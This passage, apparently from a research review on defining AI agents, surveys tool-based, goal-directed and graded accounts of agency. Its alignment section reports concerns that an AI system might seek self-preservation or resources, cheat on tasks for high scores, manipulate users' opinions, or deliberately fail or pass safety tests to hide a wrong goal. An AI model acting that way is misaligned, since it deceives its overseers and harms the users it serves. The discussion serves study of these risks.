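This makes the addition legitimate, but it also makes the theory depend on cost. Suppose a model can solve a problem only with eight steps of reasoning or with two calls, and that a call costs four times as much as a step. Then *β* is 1/4, the reasoning comes to 8 × 1/4 = 2, the calls also come to 2, and *E*\* is 2. If the cost of a call doubles, *β* falls to 1/8, the reasoning comes to 1, and *E*\* falls to 1, even though neither the problem nor the model has changed. Wang and colleagues write that epistemic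 effort is not a measure of cost, but the only conversion rate they offer between steps and calls is a ratio of costs.

It might be simpler to accept that cost is the subject. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, use a rule from the 1960s for deciding whether information is worth getting. The agent picks the action *e* that maximises

E[*V*(*I*ₑ)] − *c*(*e*)

*I*ₑ is the evidence the agent will have after *e*, *V* is the expected value of the decision it will then make, *c*(*e*) is the cost of *e*, and the E in front is an average over the possible results, not effort. The agent can always decide immediately, at zero cost. Suppose the refund assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that a charge is a duplicate. If it refunds immediately, it wrongly gives away $40 one time in ten, an average loss of $4. A one-cent lookup that settles the question therefore has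 a net value of $3.99. Further reasoning can enter the same comparison with its own cost, so the comparison needs no separate unit of effort. It also doesn't assume that the task's difficulty stays constant.

The only part of the theory's account of effort that remains valid is that tasks outside the boundary require a minimum of external effort. The model can't work out the payment history by reasoning alone. This claim is substantive, but it follows from the task sets and doesn't depend on the inequality.

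### A boundary that moves

A model that needs a calculator for a multiplication this year may not need one after further training. *AgentOrchestra* (2025), which describes a system of cooperating agents, observes that the line between tools and an agent's own abilities shifts as models take over some of the work that tools used to do. The line also shifts within a single run. Once the payment history is in the model's input, finding the number of seconds between the charges becomes a subtraction, and the task moves into the internal set.

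Memory is harder to classify as internal or external. Suppose the shop keeps a note that it charged this customer twice in March as well. If the harness pastes the note into the model's input at the start, the model uses it by reasoning, which is an internal tool. If the model has to request the same note, it uses an external tool. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, instead counts both tools and external memory as parts of the agentic system, partly because a tool call is often a single request and not a long cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Under that definition, the shop's order database is part of the agent.

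It is also somewhat unclear what makes a tool external. Wang and colleagues say that an external tool lies outside the model and brings new information or effects. A calculator meets only the first condition, since the product of two numbers already follows from the numbers. The same is true of a script that sorts 300 payments the model has already received. Wang's slides list calculators and programs as external tools, so in practice a tool seems to count as external if its computation runs outside the model.

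Wang and colleagues can answer most of this with a footnote, where they specify that a fixed agent has fixed memory and fixed tools. The boundary belongs to that agent at that moment, and training the agent or giving it a notebook makes it a different agent with a different boundary. They also expect the boundary to move during a run. One of their propositions, offered as a formal statement of an intuition, is that the internal set tends to grow as the context grows, provided the additions are relevant and don't confuse the model. This is coherent, as people also know more after reading a file. A claim such as "this model can't do that without a tool" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version, the memory and the context.

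The answer goes too far when the project page extends it into the future. For a world that produces no new kinds of task, the page's eventual goal is for the internal set to cover the whole world set, so that agents could solve everything internally. But *AgentOrchestra* holds that many tools, including robot arms, database queries and calls to other companies' systems, can't move into the model because they depend on something outside it. A model trained on every refund policy ever written would still need the payment system to return $40. For such tasks the model lacks access rather than knowledge, so "knowledge boundary" is a slightly misleading name now that the revised definition includes state changes.

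### When the tool is another agent

A coordinator can call a model stronger than itself. Wang and colleagues give an example of pure delegation in which an agent immediately calls a stronger agent and does almost no reasoning itself. Wang goes further in the slides, arguing that if models count as tools, there is no difference from the agent's perspective between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, because the small one can pass on whatever it can't do.

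Suppose the shop puts a small model in front of a large one. The small model forwards the customer's message to the large one, which looks up the order and the payments, reads the policy and issues the refund. The small model then passes the reply back to the customer. By the definition, the small model is an agent because it coordinates a tool to reach a goal, and the large model is both an agent and a tool. Yet it seems wrong to give the small model much credit for the refund.

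"Agent" and "tool" can be understood as names for roles rather than kinds of thing. For example, the same plumber is a contractor to the homeowner and an employer to her apprentice. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) takes this approach in its mathematical model of tool use. It represents agent, tool and environment as one class of object, which reads inputs and writes outputs through an internal state. This makes agent and tool "interchangeable by construction". The way they are connected determines which one is the agent, since the agent drives the tool and reads back the result.

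I find no fault with that logic, but it affects how we measure effort. The large model's reasoning is internal effort if we treat the large model as the agent, and external effort if we treat the small model as the agent. The claim that the refund took little internal effort therefore has no meaning until we choose whose effort to count. That choice also determines who gets the blame for a wrong refund, and the definition leaves it to whoever draws the diagram.

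### Epistemic and pragmatic actions

Thirty years before the Theory of Agent, the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio also divided actions by their relation to knowledge, but in a different way. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994), they studied players of Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill rows. A pragmatic action brings the player closer to a physical goal, such as getting a shape into a gap. An epistemic action is a physical action that mainly serves to make the player's thinking easier, faster or more reliable. They found that players turned shapes more often than was needed to place them, sometimes before the players could have decided where to put them.

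Kirsh and Maglio argued that players turn a shape on the screen and look at it because this is faster than turning it in their heads. A player can make a quarter turn with a key press in as little as 100 milliseconds. From a pilot test with three players, they estimated that the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds mentally.

This is awkward for the Theory of Agent. The player could have turned the shape in her head, so the task was in her internal set, and a rule that permits external tools only where they are necessary would count the key press as a fault. Kirsh and Maglio count it as good play. The exchange rate *β* can reconcile the two views, since pressing the key is at least eight times faster here. But the rule then tests whether the action was efficient instead of whether it was necessary.

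The two distinctions overlap in one case. In Kirsh and Maglio's version of the game, a shape enters from the top a row at a time, and a player who turns it early sees its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, object that this move doesn't belong with the others. No mental process could replace it, because the information wasn't yet available, so the move makes thinking possible rather than just easier. This is very nearly the knowledge boundary, since the hidden squares lie outside it and mentally turning a visible shape lies inside.

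Researchers disagree about how such moves change with practice. Kirsh and Maglio wrote that experts perform more of them, and Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that as people learned the game, they later undid a growing share of their moves. Destefano and colleagues recorded 173 games by 59 players with a much wider range of skill. Their version of the game showed each shape whole from the start, which ruled out the early turns. By all five of their criteria for moves that save thinking, the best players made few. By the looser criteria, these moves increased with skill among weaker players before declining. The researchers had expected a decline because practice makes mental processes fast enough to compete with the keyboard. In the terms of the Theory of Agent, the estimate *p* rises with practice and the player delegates less.

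Applied to the refund assistant, Kirsh and Maglio's distinction cuts across both of the others.

| Step | Theory of Agent | Effect outside the system | Kirsh and Maglio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring that the second charge is a duplicate | Internal tool | None | Not a physical action |
| Fetching the payment history | External tool | Read-only | Epistemic |
| Creating a draft refund to see whether the card is still valid | External tool | State-changing | Epistemic |
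| Issuing the refund | External tool | State-changing | Pragmatic |

The draft refund changes the shop's records, but the assistant creates it only to find something out. Liu and colleagues, who apply Kirsh and Maglio's idea to language-model agents, call this probing. They distinguish it from acquiring evidence that already exists and from putting evidence into a more useful form. The 2025 definition of an agent covered external tools only when they were used epistemically. The 2026 definition also covers pragmatic uses, but it classifies tools by where their information comes from and what they change, so it doesn't distinguish calls by their purpose.

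That omission may be prudent. Kirsh and Maglio themselves note that one action can serve both purposes at once, and Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, takes this overlap as a sign that the distinction is flawed. Destefano and colleagues describe a player who slides a shape to the wall and then three squares back. She may have been using the wall to count columns, or she may have changed her mind after seeing a better gap. The keystrokes would be the same either way. An AI agent's log has the same limitation. Liu and colleagues conclude that a list of tool calls can't show what the calls were for, and that the record should also include the decision the agent faced, its evidence before and after each call, and what it expected to learn.

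## The agent as a system that pursues goals

Asking what a tool call was for means asking about a goal, and some researchers define agents by their goals, without mentioning tools. On this view, a mouse looking for cheese is an agent, while a program that makes a hundred tool calls in a fixed order may not be. What matters is goal-directedness, the extent to which a system behaves as it does because that behaviour produces a particular outcome. Such a definition has to distinguish pursuing an outcome from merely producing it, since rivers reliably reach the sea but few people would say they are trying to.

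### The intentional stance and its formal version

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we rely on what its designers built it to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, ask what it believes and wants, and expect it to act accordingly. People who play against a chess computer usually take the intentional stance, since they can't trace the currents in its chips but can ask which move would win. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

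*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even when it only maps each position to a move, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

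Wooldridge and Jennings had a similar rule when they reserved mental terms for systems whose simplest description needs them. Orseau and colleagues turn the rule into a calculation. They describe the same behaviour in two ways, as the output of a device, which follows a table of responses, and as the output of an agent, which picks whatever serves some goal, apart from occasional errors. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

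P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

where *G* is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the possible agents, and *D* is its probability averaged over the possible devices.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, while an agent wants one of the balloons. Suppose the triangle moves ten cells to the right across open floor, with the red balloon further along the same row and the other three behind it. By the published formulas, an agent that wanted the red balloon would do this with probability 1/11, averaged over all rates of error. An agent has a 1/4 chance of wanting the red balloon, so *G*, the probability that an agent would make these moves, is about 1/44. A device with unknown responses would make them with probability 1/286. The triangle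 is therefore an agent with probability (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 87%. If all four balloons were behind it, the same ten moves would make the probability that it is an agent less than 3%.

This is sometimes called the compression account, because a system counts as an agent when its behaviour can be described more briefly by stating its goal than by listing its responses. In the general version, each extra bit in a description halves its starting weight. The result depends heavily on the choice of weights. Under one standard choice, a device description is never much longer than the agent description, because it can contain a small program that computes what an agent would do. Orseau and colleagues warn that under another choice, which also penalises slow computation, everything may look like an agent.

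Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the compression account considers only what a system actually does. They imagine a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, which makes it optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. The rock may not be the best example, because "it stays where it is" is shorter than any description of a goal, so the account would probably call the rock a device. However, a more complicated object could also be optimal by luck. Kenton and colleagues add that when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is so simple to describe that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

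### Systems that would act differently

Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A rock that a plumber had cut to fit is slightly different, because she would have cut a larger one for a wider pipe.

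They make this precise with structural causal models. Such a model is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from its direct causes and a random factor. In a heated room, for example, the thermostat controls the heater, and the heater and the weather determine the temperature. To find out what causes what, an experimenter overrides one of the rules, perhaps by forcing the heater on, and sees which other variables change.

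Kenton and colleagues add mechanism variables, which represent the rules themselves. A mechanism variable might represent whether turning the heater on warms or cools the room, while an ordinary variable represents whether the heater is on. Researchers usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in every country. An agent is an exception, because its rule for choosing depends on the rules that connect its choices to their results.

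In the main example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it may move right and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or slip left and find the cheese there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025), so its probability of getting the cheese is 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

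An experimenter can now change either mechanism, the ice or the placing of the cheese.

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that knows about the changes will choose right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. In the third row, it should head away from where the cheese is likely to be, because it will probably slip. Its choice therefore depends on both mechanisms, which makes it an agent. The mouse could learn of a change through repeated trials under the new conditions. If the experimenter secretly moved the cheese for a single trial, the mouse would have no chance to adapt, so its failure to adapt would not show whether it is an agent.

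The same kind of experiment can reveal the mouse's goal. If the experimenter changed the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. This would show that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best choice available. One assumption also excludes agents that share a goal. If a robot and the person it helps want exactly the same thing, the procedure treats them as one agent.

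### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most trained policies once the weights are frozen. A frozen Go policy would keep playing for territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. Orseau and colleagues, however, consider AlphaGo's policy network a system that strongly invites the intentional stance. They judge the network by what it does in the game it learned, while Kenton and colleagues consider what it would do in a different one.

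Kenton and colleagues, however, also consider how the object was made. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, and training in a changed game would have produced a different policy. They therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and they also count the training process of a policy as one. They admit that including this process may be inconvenient, but argue that simple agents derive much of their goal-directedness from it.

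This seems right for the thermostat, since its designers were the ones who wanted a warm room. (Whether an agent's goals must originate in the agent itself is a separate dispute.) It is less satisfactory for a trained policy that its developers have released. If such a policy reliably produces some harmful result, it will keep doing so long after training has ended, and classifying the training run as the agent would do little for the people affected.

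### A frozen model that reads about a change

A language model's weights are also frozen while people use it, but it can read about changes in the world. Suppose the shop's support assistant has two tools: tool A refunds the customer's card, and tool B gives her store credit. A faulty update swaps their effects, and the shop adds a line to the assistant's instructions saying so. If the customer then asks for her $40 back on her card, a current model would almost certainly call B.

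Like the mouse, the assistant chooses differently because its actions now have different effects. Kenton and colleagues note that this test is easy to run on people, because one can tell them that their actions have new consequences. One can test a language model the same way.

One could object that the model's policy never changed, because the weights compute a fixed function from text to text and the notice about the swap is only a new input. A thermostat also reverses its behaviour when somebody switches it from heating to cooling, and nobody would call it an agent for that reason.

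The definition doesn't settle this, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with another mouse, which sees where the cheese is before it moves. One can model the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism to which its decision rule adapts. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the second model, although both describe the same mouse. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism.

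Whether the language model counts as an agent depends on whether its policy consists of the weights alone or of the weights plus everything it has read during the run. The second option is probably more useful, because the next tool call depends on both. It also suggests better tests than a single swap, since the thermostat's switch can handle the one change its designer foresaw. The shop could tell the assistant that B works only for orders over $30, or that A fails on Sundays, and the assistant would have to work out the consequences. A tester could also cut the connection, as in the mouse example, by telling the assistant that neither tool can reach the customer's card today. If it still called B, its choice may have depended more on the wording of the notice than on the customer's $40. A model could pass some of these tests and fail others, which suggests measuring goal-directedness by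 degree instead of answering yes or no.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose such a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It returns to Dennett's idea and scores how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given outcome than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision,

MEG = max over *β* of the average of [log *π*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

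where *s* is the situation, *d* is the choice the system actually makes, and *n* is the number of options. The term *π*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) is the probability of that choice for something that pursues the outcome with a level of competence *β*, which is random when *β* is zero and perfect when *β* is infinite. "Maximum entropy" means that, at each level of success, the predicted behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, so the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal.

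Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Predicting by a coin toss gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, as does one that always runs away from it, since "it avoids cheese" predicts behaviour equally well. If the mouse's choice has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, its score is zero.

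They tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the program has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping off a cliff. The program's score for the real goal fell from 2.4 when 10% of its moves were random to 0.20 when 50% were. They also made the task easier by lengthening the goal. A program that played perfectly scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 16.8 to 21.4 when it was two to four squares long. Many policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the program was pursuing the goal.

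The score also depends on which outcome the tester asks about. Any fully predictable system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes. If a system pursues something the tester didn't think to include, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal. One of their theorems makes the right outcome a little easier to find. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for tomorrow as for next week. A tester can therefore find signs of a distant goal in a system's more immediate effects.

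Measures based on success have another weakness, which is that they confuse effort with ability. A poor chess player who tries hard may lose to a strong one who is barely paying attention. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the abilities it has. Tom Everitt, the lead author, also worked on the causal definition and the maximum entropy measure. The new score is

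GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The researchers applied it to tasks with toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. With four blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. A model that could always find the two tallest but built towers averaging 16.5 cm would score (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested each skill separately, for example by asking it only to find the height of one block.

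The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times at each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking any more. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time, so the longer conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" reduced its shortfall but didn't eliminate it.

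Newer models have replaced all eight, so these results demonstrate the method but provide little evidence about current systems. A low score is also hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring carefully. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing the goal of a short, prompt answer effectively.

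A system may also fail because it is wrong about its situation. Someone who drives to a friend's old address is still trying to visit the friend. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model for such mistaken beliefs. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text version of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made the best move 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model was probably responding to the task rather than to superficial features of the layout.

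The model also reached the goal in every run on a grid where it needed a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. They suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An evaluation based only on the stated goal would count these detours as simple errors.

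To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that reads another network's internal activity. From the activity just before the model started reasoning, the probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of cells, and it usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on this decoded map. Some of these matches must be chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid, so the figure probably overstates how many errors came from mistaken beliefs. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded one. Altering the internal activity changed the model's moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and they acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link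 between the map and the behaviour.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, think that goal-directedness and autonomy are not enough to define an agent. They also require that a system act on its own beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and that an observer be able to trace those actions to their internal causes. They measure agency by empowerment, which is how much information a system's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. For example, if three actions reliably lead to three different observations, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, empowerment is zero.

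Wilson and colleagues demonstrate this in a simple maze with a program whose beliefs and preferences are separate, readable parts. A language model isn't divided this way, so one would first have to find its beliefs and preferences, which Arghal and colleagues tried to do with their probe. Empowerment also measures what a system could bring about rather than whether it pursues goals, so a system with many options and no preferences among them could still score highly.

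### Does agency depend on the observer?

All of these measures require someone to choose the outcome, the variables or the starting weights. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

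Abel and colleagues conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The boundary of a thermostat, for example, could include the heater or leave it out. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in the model, as Kenton and colleagues had already said of their own method. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of doing so. And a policy that responds to each input in a fixed way is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the policy itself has to change. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work.

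Some researchers who build these measures accept the first conclusion and keep developing them. Kenton and colleagues write that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model. Once those are fixed, though, an experiment can show whether the mouse adapts. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the broken-thermostat problem by scoring a system against outcomes that exclude its own actions. These responses don't refute Abel and colleagues, but they show that people who agree on a frame can still learn something new.

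The claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is harder to accept. A person's height depends on whether we include her shoes, but we have good reasons to leave them out. Dennett's test gives us a reason to prefer some frames, and Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose. Saying that the broken thermostat wants 20° lets us predict nothing more than saying that it is stuck at 20°, so we can drop the goal. Choosing a boundary mostly means saying which system we are asking about. The argument has more force in borderline cases such as the working thermostat and the frozen policy, where reasonable frames give different answers. A regulator who writes a rule about "goal-directed systems" would therefore also have to specify the frame.

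### Why alignment researchers care about goals

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a practical reason to define agents by their goals, because many of them most fear a highly capable system that pursues the wrong goal. Kenton and colleagues warn that a system may pursue its goal in harmful ways under conditions its designers didn't anticipate. They add that it may try to acquire resources or preserve itself, because both help with almost any goal. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical rules require people to pursue their goals only within limits. For example, people may make money, but not by fraud. A system that cheats on a task to get a high score may be strongly goal-directed but ignore such limits.

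None of this depends on which tools the system has. A program that recommends articles or videos and is scored on clicks may do better by pushing its users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to score the program on the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, and a causal diagram seemed to show that the program would then have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers build it from past clicks, users' reactions to recommendations affect its predictions, and therefore the program's policy. By the causal definition, the program could then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way. A rule based only on state-changing tools would miss this influence, because the changes happen in users' opinions.

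Tests of behaviour are least reliable in the case alignment researchers fear most. As Arghal and colleagues note, a system with the wrong goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if that served its goal. A measure based on its behaviour during testing could then score it highly for pursuing the goal its developers wanted. This is the main argument for also looking at a model's internal activity, although a probe that roughly locates a goal square on a small grid is far from able to find a hidden goal.

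## Agency as a matter of degree

Researchers who measure goal-directedness treat it as a matter of degree, and many people who work on AI governance take the same view of agency as a whole. They would ask how much of an agent a system is, and in which respects, rather than whether it is one.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use the task of writing a literature review to illustrate degrees of agency. Someone who uses a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching and selecting itself. Chan and colleagues list four characteristics and hold that a system has more agency the more of them it has, especially in combination. They don't specify the point at which a tool becomes an agent, which is hard to determine.

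### Three sets of dimensions

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" lists four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic: underspecification (how far the system can reach a goal without being told how), directness of impact (how much it affects the world without a person in between), goal-directedness, and long-term planning.

In OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues also see "no clear line" between agents and the language models of the time. They define agenticness as how well a system can reach complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes and with little supervision. They treat each part of this definition as a dimension of agenticness. For example, a program that plays any board game copes with more complex environments than one that plays only chess. A human customer-service representative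 is more adaptable than a rule-based system because she can handle a request nobody has made before.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. Limited control over a simulated environment is level 1. The level rises by one for each step from limited to intermediate to comprehensive control, and by one for each step from a simulated environment to one the system affects only through people to the physical world. Comprehensive control of a physical environment is two steps up on both scales, which makes it level 5.

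| Aspect | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without people | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy |
| Pursuing goals | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal complexity |
| Working out how to act | Underspecification | Adaptability | Part of goal complexity |
| Surroundings | None | Environmental complexity | Efficacy |
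| Range of tasks | None | Part of goal complexity | Generality |

The three schemes overlap most on acting without people and pursuing goals. They differ on generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider it one of four core properties of an agent, while Shavit and colleagues treat it as separate from agenticness, even though their definition of goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system can achieve.

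Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use their levels to draw up profiles of four systems, including two language models that are now old.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, so it is clearly more of an agent. But the Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude and less generality, so their profiles don't determine which is more of an agent. Only three of the six pairs can be ranked this way. Adding up the levels would rank all four systems, with Waymo on 14, Claude on 13, ChatGPT-3.5 on 10 and AlphaGo on 7. But that ranking depends on a level of generality counting as much as a level of efficacy, which nobody has shown.

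The levels also leave room for judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo's efficacy at 1 because the program can't change the rules of its simulated game and affects only who wins. Its complete mastery of the game could also be read as comprehensive control, which would put its efficacy at 3.

### Autonomy by the user's role

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

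*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role. In the paper's example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and the agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

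| Level and user's role | What happens | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request. | Control everything |
| 2. Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data. | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks which literature to explore further. | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
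| 4. Approver | The agent asks only for passwords and for approval of important choices, such as the report's format. | Approve or reject |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone. | Read the log or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

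The names of the levels can be misleading. Lassiter and Bent compare this scale with one by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and an "agent" only at level 5, where it is fully autonomous.

An agent's place on the scale also depends on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the refund example is the customer. If the shop required an employee to approve every refund, the customer would still be little more than an observer, so the assistant would be near the top of the scale even though it couldn't issue a refund by itself. For agents that serve the public, the scale works only if it also covers the people who supervise them.

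Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a threshold *T*, a person or another AI system helps a little more in each round, starting with approvals, until the agent passes. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time alone and 90% of the time with approvals. It is level 5 if *T* is 60% and level 4 if *T* is 80%. The result depends on the threshold and on how good the agent is at the tasks. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much its developer makes it ask for. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability.

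### Three requirements and five dimensions

Bent combines a yes-or-no test with a graded scale. To be an agent, a system must meet three minimum requirements. It must be able to have a measurable effect on its environment, one that is meaningful, lasting and observable by others. It must be goal-directed, which for Bent means adapting its goals to the circumstances and pursuing them through several planned steps. And it must have state awareness, a representation of its environment that influences its decisions and persists between interactions. A basic chatbot fails all three, since it changes nothing outside the conversation, only reacts to prompts and keeps nothing afterwards.

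Bent then grades the systems that pass on five dimensions, with an example for each level.

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A robotic arm that picks up parts from set locations | A delivery robot that steers around obstacles | A household robot that cooks and cleans |
| Goal-directed behaviour | A stock system that rearranges part of a warehouse as supplies change | A project assistant that weighs deadlines against workload | A teaching system that forms abstract aims, such as critical thinking |
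| Temporal coherence | A smart-home system that remembers recent preferences | A personal assistant that remembers preferences across conversations | A research system that connects failures from months ago with new results |
| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier that learns in periodic training sessions | A quality-control system that adapts to new products as it runs | A traffic system that applies one district's lessons to another |
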